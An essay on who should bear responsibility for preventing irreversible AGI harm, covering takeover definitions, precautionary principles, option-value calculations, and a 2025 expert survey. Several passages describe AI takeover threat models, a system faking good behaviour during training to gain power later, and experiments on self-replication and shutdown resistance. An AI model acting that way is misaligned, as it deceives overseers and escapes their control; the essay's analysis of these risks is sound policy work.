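# Who should bear responsibility for preventing irreversible harm from artificial general intelligence

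## What responsibility and irreversible harm mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers think it could lead to harm that nobody could undo. In the worst case, AI systems would permanently take control of the world from humans. Law and ordinary morality deal with most harm after it has happened. People find out who did it, and the culprit pays compensation, apologises or goes to prison. This doesn't work if the harm removes the people and institutions that would investigate and punish it. Asking who should bear responsibility for such harm therefore mostly means asking what duties apply before anything goes wrong, and whether anyone is able to carry them out.

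### AGI and takeover

Researchers do not agree on where AGI begins. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the threshold at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes to measure it with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, sets a higher threshold, requiring an AI to be at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task that does not require physical action. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions based on comparison with humans, arguing that human cognition is not general, and favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

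The disagreement matters in practice because a company that has promised to do something "at AGI" can always argue that AGI has not arrived. Systems could also be dangerous before they are called AGI. Bengio thinks a system equal to the best human AI researchers would be enough to pose this danger, because its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and speed up the next round of development. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), adds that capabilities in narrow domains could already lead to society-scale catastrophes.

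A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, or a few people using them, gain power over humanity that nobody can take back. Loss of control is a wider term for any case in which AI systems act outside their developers' authority and the developers cannot promptly stop them, whether temporarily or permanently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term more narrowly, for cases with no clear path to regaining control. Older accounts of takeover describe a rapid seizure of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which is critical of the newer scenarios, describes a more recent group of writers who expect human influence to erode slowly as people hand over more and more decisions to systems that do the job better.

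People who see a risk of AI takeover point out that a system with almost any goal will pursue it more successfully if nobody switches it off and it has more control over its surroundings. Bengio argues that developers do not know how to ensure that a system smarter than people would behave as intended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a capable system with the wrong goals could fake good behaviour during training and gain power later.

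Some skeptics of this reasoning hold that AGI is impossible or many decades away, and others that companies will build only well-behaved systems because safe products are in their interest. The direct evidence is also limited. The Singapore Consensus describes experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component capabilities, which does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Bengio answers that with stakes this high, the burden of proof lies on those who say there is nothing to worry about. This is a claim about how to act under uncertainty, so someone could accept it and still think a takeover unlikely.

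### Looking back and looking forward

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, by blame, punishment or payment, for something that has happened. *Defining retrospective responsibility* uses the standard case of a child who spills a glass of milk and a mother who sees the puddle and knows at once who did it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a parent's responsibility for caring for a child. That responsibility is forward-looking, a duty to make sure that things go well or that some harm does not occur. The parent has this duty before the child comes to any harm, and even if the child never does.

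The two kinds of responsibility often overlap. A lifeguard who wanders off has failed in a duty even if nobody is in the water. If a swimmer then drowns, people will blame the lifeguard for neglecting that duty. But a forward-looking duty can exist even when there will never be any harm to blame someone for. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) points out that physicists now know this was physically impossible, but that it was still a real risk because people have to decide on the knowledge they have. Whoever ordered the test therefore had a duty to check first, and would have done wrong by skipping the calculation even though the atmosphere could not have ignited. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI takeover will turn out to be impossible can still hold that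 developers ought to find out.

Blame can also hinder prevention. *Varieties of responsibility*, a paper on the ethics of innovation, argues that making innovators answerable for product failures makes them less willing to learn about defects and take on preventive duties. For example, a company may avoid safety tests that could later be used as evidence against it. How strong this effect is in AI development is unclear, and presumably depends on whether a company can escape blame by not looking for defects.

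### Irreversible, catastrophic, irreparable

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) suggests judging irreversibility on a scale, by how much it would cost to reverse a loss, instead of drawing a sharp line. He notes that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way, so a man who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, but nobody worried about irreversible harm means this. People can restore a developed site or even a lost forest if they spend enough, though the cost is sometimes prohibitive, and no amount of money can reverse a death. On this approach, irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo at any realistic cost.

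Whether a harm is permanent is a separate question from how large it is. Losing a wisdom tooth, to take Sunstein's example, is permanent but calls for no special precautions. Catastrophic harm is harm on a very large scale, and humanity may recover from it. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. Both would be horrible, but humanity could eventually rebuild. He also notes that the same events could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups, so whether a harm is reversible depends partly on who is harmed.

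Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, explains the legal term "irreparable harm" as a loss after which nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or for which the available remedies are inadequate. Harm can be irreparable without being a catastrophe, as when one person dies. American judges will refuse a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party before the trial is over, unless the plaintiff shows that irreparable harm is likely. Sunstein adds that the harm must also be serious.

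An existential catastrophe is the extreme case, both immense and permanent. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half can apply even if nobody dies. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists three classes of existential risk besides extinction, including one in which humanity reaches a high level of technology in a form that is dismally flawed and beyond repair. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this idea to AI, describing how people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any real say over where civilisation goes. This would require an extensive loss of influence that people have no realistic way to regain, not just more automation.

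*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so relegates events of mass suffering to a lesser class. This has some force as a complaint about priorities, although Bostrom does say that a disaster is not acceptable just because it is endurable. The high bar is still useful for discussing responsibility, because it picks out the cases in which remedies after the event fail completely. Bostrom's use of "humanity" seems a more serious problem. He means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the biological species, so a takeover by machines that went on to build a flourishing civilisation might not count as an existential catastrophe, even though it would irreversibly harm the people who had lost their say.

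### Why the duty has to come first

Holding someone to account through blame requires people who can establish what happened and whose disapproval matters to the culprit. Compensation requires a claimant, a court, and a defendant whose assets the court can reach. A society can learn from a mistake only if it can try again. Bostrom concludes in his 2002 article that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, and that societies must foresee such dangers and bear the cost of preventing them. He remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because the winner could never collect, and the same is true of anyone who hoped to sue for damages over an extinction.

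A takeover that left people alive would defeat the remedies less obviously. Courts and legislatures might still operate, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a condition in which formal authority persists after effective influence has gone. Court judgments would then not bind whoever held real power. Punishing the machines is no more promising. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that if an AI can improve itself quickly by human standards, strategies that rely on people reacting to it, restraining it or punishing it will probably fail in the long run.

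Still, punishment works mostly by deterring people in advance, as when drivers slow down for fear of fines. This is the main reason to take liability seriously as a tool of prevention. But a threat deters people only to the extent that they expect someone to carry it out. A company that runs a small risk of causing an AI takeover has no reason to fear a lawsuit over it, because none would follow. This is an extreme case of what lawyers call being judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages. Liability can still deter lesser harms along the way, such as accidents and near misses, which the survivors can both punish and learn from. It is uncertain whether AI development would produce enough of these before anything irreversible happened. The SCAI paper recommends actively looking for warning signs, and it states that their existence is an assumption.

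Acting early means acting on poor evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, calls this the "evidence dilemma." Rules made too soon may be useless or even harmful, while waiting may leave society exposed. Both acting and waiting can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein notes that in climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and a shift to nuclear power carries lasting hazards of its own. With AI, the obvious example is medicine, since patients may die while a cure is delayed. Bengio would still rather see the cure for cancer arrive a little later than risk everyone dying or losing their freedom. Even if one agrees with him, knowing that a harm is irreversible is not enough to determine how large the risk must be to justify a given delay.

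### Who has the duty

People usually assign a party the duty to prevent harm for one of four reasons: it creates the risk, can stop it, profits from it, or holds public authority. With AGI, these reasons point to different parties, whereas with an ordinary factory they tend to point to the owner, who runs the hazardous process, could shut it down and earns money from it, under the oversight of a government inspector.

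The company that trains a system initially creates the risk, but others may be able to stop it. For example, the operator of a data centre can cut off the power to a model it had no part in designing. Nobody can fairly be asked to do more than they are able to do. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand note the common assumption that people cannot be responsible for things beyond their control, and observe that some risks of a new technology cannot be known until they occur. A developer that lost control of a system could defend itself on these grounds. The defence is weak if the developer knew beforehand that it had no reliable means of control, because it still chose to train the system.

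Profiting from AI is a reason to bear responsibility for its harms, because it is unfair to take the gains and leave the losses to others. Bengio thinks AI companies are doing this now. He calls AI risk an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction, and compares AI companies to fossil fuel producers and to the makers of thalidomide, a drug with horrible side effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that many AI harms fall on outsiders and that legal liability for them remains unclear. Responsibility based on profit also extends to investors, even those with no technical control.

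The case for public authority is that markets will probably do too little to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls a reduction in this risk a global public good, because everyone benefits from it, including those who contribute nothing. Governments can require everyone to contribute, but they often don't know enough to decide what to require, because much of the relevant information about AI systems is proprietary and stays with the developers.

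### The problem of many hands

When several parties contribute to an outcome, each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual solutions hold whoever is at the top, or the group as a whole, responsible. Thompson thought these distort the notion of responsibility, and he preferred to judge each person by what that person caused and willed. Even by that standard, nobody might be responsible for some harms the SCAI paper mentions, such as a widespread and irreversible addiction to a technology that no single entity developed.

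*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes a backward-looking version of the problem, where something has gone wrong and nobody can tell who is responsible, from a forward-looking one, where a group has to act together but has not arranged to. An example from *Being implicated*, a philosophical article on guilt and indignation, shows how bad the forward-looking version can be. A house collapses in an earthquake and a beam pins a man to the floor. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him calling and walk on. Any two of them could have lifted the beam, but one alone could not have lifted it or fetched help. The man dies. Each passer-by deserves indignation for ignoring him, yet it is not true of any one of them that he died because that person walked on.

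An AI developer that considers stopping while its rivals continue can compare itself to the lone passer-by, whose help would have made no difference. In the example, telling each person to help is not enough, because a person who obeyed would still have been alone at the beam. Somebody also needs the duty of bringing the helpers together. Bengio considers this task very important for AI. He writes that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could refrain from any experiment with a real chance of producing an uncontrolled AGI, and would no longer absolutely need to solve the technical problem of control. He does not think they are close to such coordination.

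Four questions therefore apply to any rule, promise, lawsuit or treaty meant to prevent irreversible harm from AGI. Who should act, based on who creates the risk, who has the power to stop it, who profits or who holds public office? Who can act, given what they know and control? If conscience is not enough, what will make them act, such as a penalty, a court order, the loss of a market or a rival's conduct? And will they act in time? The deadline is the last moment when someone could still change the outcome, and in a gradual takeover that moment might pass unnoticed.

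## Environmental law and the duty to act before irreversible damage

Environmental lawyers have long dealt with harms that might be permanent but that nobody can yet prove. Their answer is the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. German officials worked with a forerunner of it in the mid-1970s, and governments have since written versions into many treaties and declarations. The best known, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), bars governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

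### Weak and strong precaution

Read literally, Principle 15 only bars governments from postponing cost-effective measures just because the science is uncertain. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, classes this as a weak version of the precautionary principle. He thinks no reasonable person could object to it, but that it is worth stating because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that people should not take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

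Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration places its duty on states, each according to its capabilities. A company whose factory might poison a river has no duty under it until a government imposes one, and the government first needs enough evidence to justify it. Some lawyers argue that precaution has become binding custom among states. If they are right, the custom might extend to how states deal with AI, but it would still bind companies only indirectly.

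A stronger reading requires whoever creates a risk to prove that it is acceptable. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and declared that "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public" should bear the burden of proof. Sunstein quotes a stricter version from the president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, which would block a risky activity until scientific evidence showed that the damage would not occur.

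This changes who bears the burden of uncertainty. Suppose nobody knows whether a new AI system could escape its developer's control. On the weak reading, the developer may train and release it until a regulator collects enough evidence to intervene, and the developer holds most of that evidence. On the strong reading, the developer has to wait until it has done the research and persuaded someone else that the system is safe. The strong reading also gives companies more reason to look for defects. A company that fears blame after an accident may prefer not to look, but a company that must prove safety before it starts can't avoid looking. It would also have a reason to produce flattering evidence, so someone independent would have to check its work.

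Sunstein remarks that everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show. If an AI developer had to prove that no takeover could ever follow, the rule would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to prove this. If the developer had to present reasonable evidence to a licensing body, the rule would resemble drug approval.

Regulators can also take milder measures than prohibition. Sunstein lists four versions of the precautionary principle, which he takes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The mildest is only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. The second requires a margin of safety, which keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Unless an activity's supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk, the third requires the best available technology and the fourth forbids the activity. For AI, a margin of safety might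 mean a cap on the computing power used in training, and the best available technology might mean the most secure containment that any developer has achieved. A government could therefore put the burden of proof on developers and still let most of them keep working.

### Duties to people who do not exist yet

Principle 15 doesn't explain why anyone owes precaution to people who will be born long after them. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1980) tried to supply a reason in *Technology and Responsibility*. He argued that modern technology had introduced actions so new in scale and consequence that earlier ethics could not cover them. Earlier moralists, he thought, had assumed that the human condition was fixed. Their rules about justice, charity and honesty still hold between neighbours, but they were never meant for actions that could change the conditions of life for everyone who comes later.

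On Jonas's view, people become responsible for not ruining the future once they have the power to ruin it. Jonas (1981), in *The concept of responsibility*, wrote that because present actions reach so far into the future and have such large effects, responsibility moves to the centre of ethics, where it had never stood before. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* bases these duties on a secular metaphysics instead of on religion, and it rewrites Kant's categorical imperative. According to transnational.live's article on the book, also titled *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), the new version requires that the effects of a person's action be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

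This duty comes from power, so it doesn't depend on what future people could offer in return. They cannot vote, sue or bargain with anyone alive now. For AGI, the duty would fall most heavily on the developers who could cause a takeover and on the governments that could stop them. Jonas's test also requires human life to be "genuine", so a world in which people lived comfortably while machines made every important decision could fail it. So could a world in which a flourishing machine civilisation had replaced people, although Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe might not cover it.

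Jonas saw that the important actions were now collective, but his imperative is addressed to a single person and does not settle how to divide the duty among a company's engineers, its investors and its regulators. He treated the political conditions for responsible conduct as secondary to the philosophical foundations. The imperative also does not settle how probable a threat must be to rule out an action, which matters because almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to ruin.

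### The value of waiting

Economists have a more exact argument for caution about irreversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A standard illustration, which appears in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, is a forest that a government could turn into farmland. If it clears the forest now, it cannot preserve it later, whereas if it preserves the forest now, it can still do either. Option value is what the government gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more. (Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from another concept of the same name.)

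Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe. Proceeding now brings an immediate gain of 10, followed by a further gain of 100 if the technology is safe or a permanent loss of 1,000 if it is not. The expected value of proceeding now is 10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000), which is 0. Now suppose people can instead wait one period, find out whether the technology is safe, and proceed only if it is. They give up the immediate 10, but they have a 90% chance of gaining 100 and no chance of losing 1,000, so the expected value of waiting is 90.

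The advantage of waiting depends on two assumptions, that the harm is permanent and that people learn something in the meantime.

| Situation | Proceed now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is permanent and waiting reveals the truth | 0 | 90 |
| The harm can be undone for 20 | 98 | 90 |
| The loss is permanent and waiting teaches nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The loss is permanent and waiting reveals half of the dangers | 0 | 40 |

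If people can undo the harm for 20, proceeding now is worth 10 + 90 − 2 = 98, so it is better to go ahead and fix any problem later. If people learn nothing by waiting, the same gamble one period later is worth −10, because they lose the initial 10. Their best choice is then never to proceed, which is worth 0, no better than proceeding now. In the last row, a safety test always passes a safe technology and catches a dangerous one half of the time. Waiting for this test is still clearly worthwhile.

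Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If proceeding in the second period is worth B and not proceeding is worth 0, the option value is E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0), where E stands for the expected value. The first term is the value of choosing after learning B, and the second is the value of choosing without learning it. In the example these are 90 and 0. The option value can never be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. Fisher's result holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome and not about risk.

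The example also shows why it matters who decides. Suppose the developer collects all the gains but can lose at most 50, through bankruptcy. For the developer, proceeding now is worth 10 + 90 − 5 = 95, and waiting is worth 90. It will proceed, even though proceeding is worth nothing to society as a whole. Even a careful, well-informed developer would undervalue the option to wait, because it doesn't bear most of the loss. Someone who answers for the whole loss therefore has to make the decision or change what the developer stands to lose.

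The option value may be small in real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. There are few other estimates, and nobody can assume that the option value of delaying AGI is large.

### Sunstein's objection and his narrower principle

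The strong version of the precautionary principle can contradict itself. Sunstein defines it as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all" because most decisions carry risks on every side. For example, a regulator who keeps a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease, so strong precaution forbids both approving the drug and withholding it.

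He thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to believe that nature is benign and new technology is not. This is also why countries are cautious about different things. Europe has taken more precautions than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has taken more about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations.

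The same problem arises with AGI. A strong precautionary principle would forbid training a system that might take over the world. It would also forbid stopping if people might then die of diseases the system could have cured, or if a less careful developer might build it first. Anyone who uses the principle against only one of these choices is assuming that its risks matter more, and needs to argue for that assumption.

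Irreversibility could be part of such an argument. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a narrower rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. Sunstein later described this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and keep flexibility while new information comes in. In the example above, the premium is the 10 that people give up by waiting. He adds a separate principle for catastrophic outcomes, under which special precautions against the worst case make sense.

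These principles avoid the paralysis because regulators can weigh the value of keeping an option open against what they would have to give up to do so. They can decline if the sacrifice is too great or if nobody expects to learn anything by waiting. But the principles assume that someone can preserve the status quo. A government can stop a bulldozer at the edge of a forest, but if it stops one AI developer while developers elsewhere continue, it makes the sacrifice and may still lose the option.

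### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom recommends maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers this as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, for people concerned with the good of humanity as a whole. His reason is that an existential catastrophe would destroy a future so valuable that the ordinary costs and benefits of a decision look small next to it.

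If the loss of 1,000 in the example stands for an existential catastrophe, Bostrom's rule and the calculation of option value both favour waiting until the truth is known. They give different answers if the danger is small. Suppose the technology has a 0.5% chance of causing the permanent loss. The expected loss from proceeding immediately is then 5, which is less than the loss of 10 from waiting, so someone following the expected values would proceed. Someone following Bostrom's rule would wait, because waiting removes the 0.5% chance, and would respond that 1,000 is far too low a figure for an existential catastrophe. The disagreement is then about how much the long-term future is worth.

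A permanent ban on advanced AI could violate Bostrom's rule, because he also counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe. A temporary delay would be acceptable unless it raised other existential risks, such as a war or an engineered pandemic that AI would have helped to prevent. The rule avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes, since people can rank their options by the probability of existential catastrophe alone. But nobody has good estimates of that probability, with or without a delay.

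### Does the argument carry over to AI?

The most obvious difficulty is that delaying AI means losing some of its benefits. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics website, mentions that AI has already helped develop vaccines and model how proteins fold. In the example, however, the loss from delay would have to rise from 10 to more than 100 before proceeding now became the better choice. A delay of some months to run decisive tests would probably meet this standard, but a delay of decades might not.

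The danger may also grow during the delay. The OECD chapter notes that global warming continues while governments wait for better science, and that it may be irreversible. If one AI developer pauses, its rivals go on training systems, chips keep improving, and stopping later may become harder. A pause by a single company therefore seems much less valuable than a pause by all of them. Precaution can still be justified, but only a party that can make every developer wait can keep the option of stopping open.

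A more fundamental objection is that some safety knowledge may come only from building the systems. Researchers could hardly have studied how a large language model deceives people before anyone had trained one. If researchers learn nothing by waiting, the advantage of waiting disappears, as in the third row of the table. The usual reply is that researchers can meanwhile study weaker systems, improve their tests, and build more capable systems in small steps, stopping after each one to see what they have learned. This seems right as long as each step is reversible and the weaker systems misbehave in the same ways as the stronger ones. Tests would give misleading results for a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to misbehave.

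The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, points out that each decision to develop a slightly more advanced AI system may add very little risk, while all of the decisions together add a great deal. For example, if a hundred steps each carry an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the combined chance is about 9.5%. A regulator who assessed each step separately and acted only on risks above 1% would approve them all, even though the combined risk is almost ten times that threshold. The precautionary principle doesn't settle whether to assess each step or the whole series. Vredenburgh expects politicians to focus on the short term, given their record on climate change.

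The company that trains the next model is badly placed to answer for the total risk across models and companies, because it can truthfully say that its own model adds little. Somebody has to be responsible for adding up these risks, and at present that would have to be a government or an international body.

People also can't count on an accident to warn them in time. Vredenburgh compares some AI risks to a financial crisis. For years before a crash, banks hold less and less cash and nothing goes wrong, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Then the system passes a tipping point, and a shock it would once have absorbed brings it down. After the last crisis, central banks began to run stress tests to find such weaknesses earlier, and Vredenburgh thinks societies need something similar for AI. She also considers a regulator who keeps safety rules loose, hoping a moderate accident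 will build support for a ban. The regulator would be using the victims as a mere means to help others, and couldn't be sure the accident would stay moderate.

### Is takeover too speculative?

Many critics would not make these calculations at all, because they think an AI takeover is too speculative to create duties for anyone. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and address the harms AI was already causing. The precautionary principle gives this objection some support. It applies when scientists lack *full* certainty, which suggests that they need some evidence. Even for the strong version, Sunstein requires a threshold of scientific plausibility, since otherwise anyone could block anything by imagining a disaster. Ethics Unwrapped doubts that the case for AI catastrophe meets such a threshold, because the experts disagree so strongly.

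In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Institutions already work this way. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one would be much worse. Criminal courts require strong proof of guilt, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. For Price, opposing expert views on AI therefore don't offset each other. Those who want to set the concern aside have to be extremely confident and consider how likely they are to be wrong.

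The arithmetic of waiting partly supports Price. If the permanent loss would be 1,000, proceeding immediately is better than waiting to learn the truth only if the chance of that loss is below 1%. If the loss would be 1,000,000, the chance has to be below 1 in 100,000. Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and calls this rate a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. The bound is hard to apply because it isn't clear whether a "flight" would be a training run, a release or a year of operation.

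If the possible loss is large enough, however, this reasoning seems to require everyone to take even absurdly unlikely threats seriously. Someone could also invent an equally large disaster that AI would prevent, and demand that developers speed up. Price would presumably answer that we should listen to people with relevant expertise, and he notes that the people worried about AI include some of the leading scientists in the field. Relying on experts excludes pure invention, but other major figures disagree, and expertise in building AI systems is not the same as expertise in forecasting their effects on the world.

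Taking a risk seriously on weak evidence also does not require a ban. For the weak version of precaution, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only further research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. On this approach, someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely could oppose a ban on AGI and still accept that developers have a duty to investigate the risk and disclose what they find. The threat's speculative nature is a reason to research it, and developers are best placed to do much of that research because they have the systems.

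Price's main example shows that finding a danger is not enough to prevent it. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its boosters, had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated it at about 1 in 100. But there were at least managers whose job was to listen to the engineers, and investigators knew whom to hold responsible. Price wrote in 2023 that no such institutions existed for AGI. Until they do, he thinks, the responsibility falls on everyone able to influence the discussion, including scientists and journals such as *Nature*, though none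 of them has the authority to stop an AGI system from being launched.

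## A survey of 272 experts on who should prevent AI harm

Jonas's ethics and the Rio Declaration leave open how companies, governments and everyone else should divide the duty to prevent a disaster. In the autumn of 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries a version of this question. The specialists assigned the most responsibility to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that set rules for it (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They expected users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to the harm.

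### How the survey worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgements in several anonymous rounds. In September 2025, each expert rated a set of risks and could explain the ratings in writing. The researchers then showed everyone charts of the answers and the written comments, without names, and the experts could change their ratings in October and again in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

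Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from a misunderstood definition. Some experts changed their minds. One assigned governments more responsibility for AI that works worse for some groups than for others, reasoning that only governments can set binding standards.

The list of 24 risks ran from fraud and loss of privacy to misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with those of their designers or users. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They considered seven kinds of actor:

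- developers of general-purpose AI, who include the frontier developers
- developers of specialised AI
- deployers, who build AI into their products or operations
- infrastructure providers, who supply computing power or data
- governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies
- users
- people whom AI decisions affect indirectly

The responsibility scale ran from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). A second five-point scale measured vulnerability, which combined how exposed an actor was to a risk with how badly the harm would affect it.

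### Developers and governments at the top

General-purpose developers received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governance actors for most risks. The affected public received 2 or 3 for most risks. The study describes the responsibility of infrastructure providers as comparatively low, but elsewhere lists them among the actors with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The category is awkward because it includes both companies that rent out computing power, which may be able to cut off a dangerous system, and companies that sell data, which cannot. The experts generally agreed most about who was primarily responsible and least about who was moderately responsible.

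The vulnerability ratings showed the opposite pattern. Users and the affected public received 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, general-purpose developers typically 3 or 4, and infrastructure providers 2 for most. Saeri and colleagues point out that this mismatch is normal in dangerous industries. In aviation, for example, passengers die in crashes that engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing. Aviation addresses this with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, which for AI are only beginning to appear or do not exist. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that laws and treaties may become necessary because competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down.

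The study attributes developers' moderate vulnerability to lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to their reputations. None of these would affect them after an irreversible harm such as an AI takeover, although developers would lose control of the future along with everyone else. One expert on the panel noted that a developer could earn trillions by automating the whole economy and would never have to pay for a human extinction its system caused.

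In their published comments, the experts disagree about where in the supply chain to act. Several hold deployers primarily responsible, for example because they choose a system's default settings and safeguards. Another wanted more emphasis on developers and compared them to social media platforms, which are a better place to stop false information than the millions of people who share it. An expert who would hold users more responsible than developers compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will make blunt knives and criminals will use clubs instead. This expert was writing about discrimination, and the comparison seems much weaker for misalignment, where a system could cause harm its user didn't intend.

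### Who is responsible for misalignment

Takeover falls partly under three of the 24 risks and is not listed separately. The three are misalignment, "dangerous capabilities" (such as an AI's ability to deceive people, attack computer networks or spread copies of itself) and "power centralization", since a few people could use AI to seize power.

The study charts responsibility ratings for individual risks, but its text discusses them in groups. It reports that agreement on the high responsibility of general-purpose AI developers was particularly common for malicious use and for the safety of AI systems, the group that includes misalignment. In the supplement's one comment on who is responsible for misalignment, an expert named governments among the main actors, arguing that only they can efficiently defuse a race between developers, especially across borders, and impose strong safety requirements.

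Another expert rated infrastructure providers as extremely vulnerable to misalignment, because a system that gained control of their computers could pursue its own goals much more effectively. This is far from the rating of 2 that these companies received for most risks. If the expert is right, the companies have a stronger interest in preventing such a takeover than the overall results suggest.

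### The chance of a catastrophe

The experts also estimated how much harm each risk would do in the five years to September 2030. Each of them divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that nobody would take additional measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the average probabilities they gave to catastrophic harm from the three risks closest to takeover:

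| Risk | No additional measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the panel's average. They indicate how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. They don't show whether the experts were right or how much they disagreed, which was a great deal about catastrophic outcomes.

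The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in areas such as democracy and privacy. One expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good overall. A large economy could recover from that, but the results don't separate recoverable losses from human extinction or permanent authoritarian rule, so none of these figures is the probability of a takeover. The figures also can't be added together, because the risks overlap. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the probability of human extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century.

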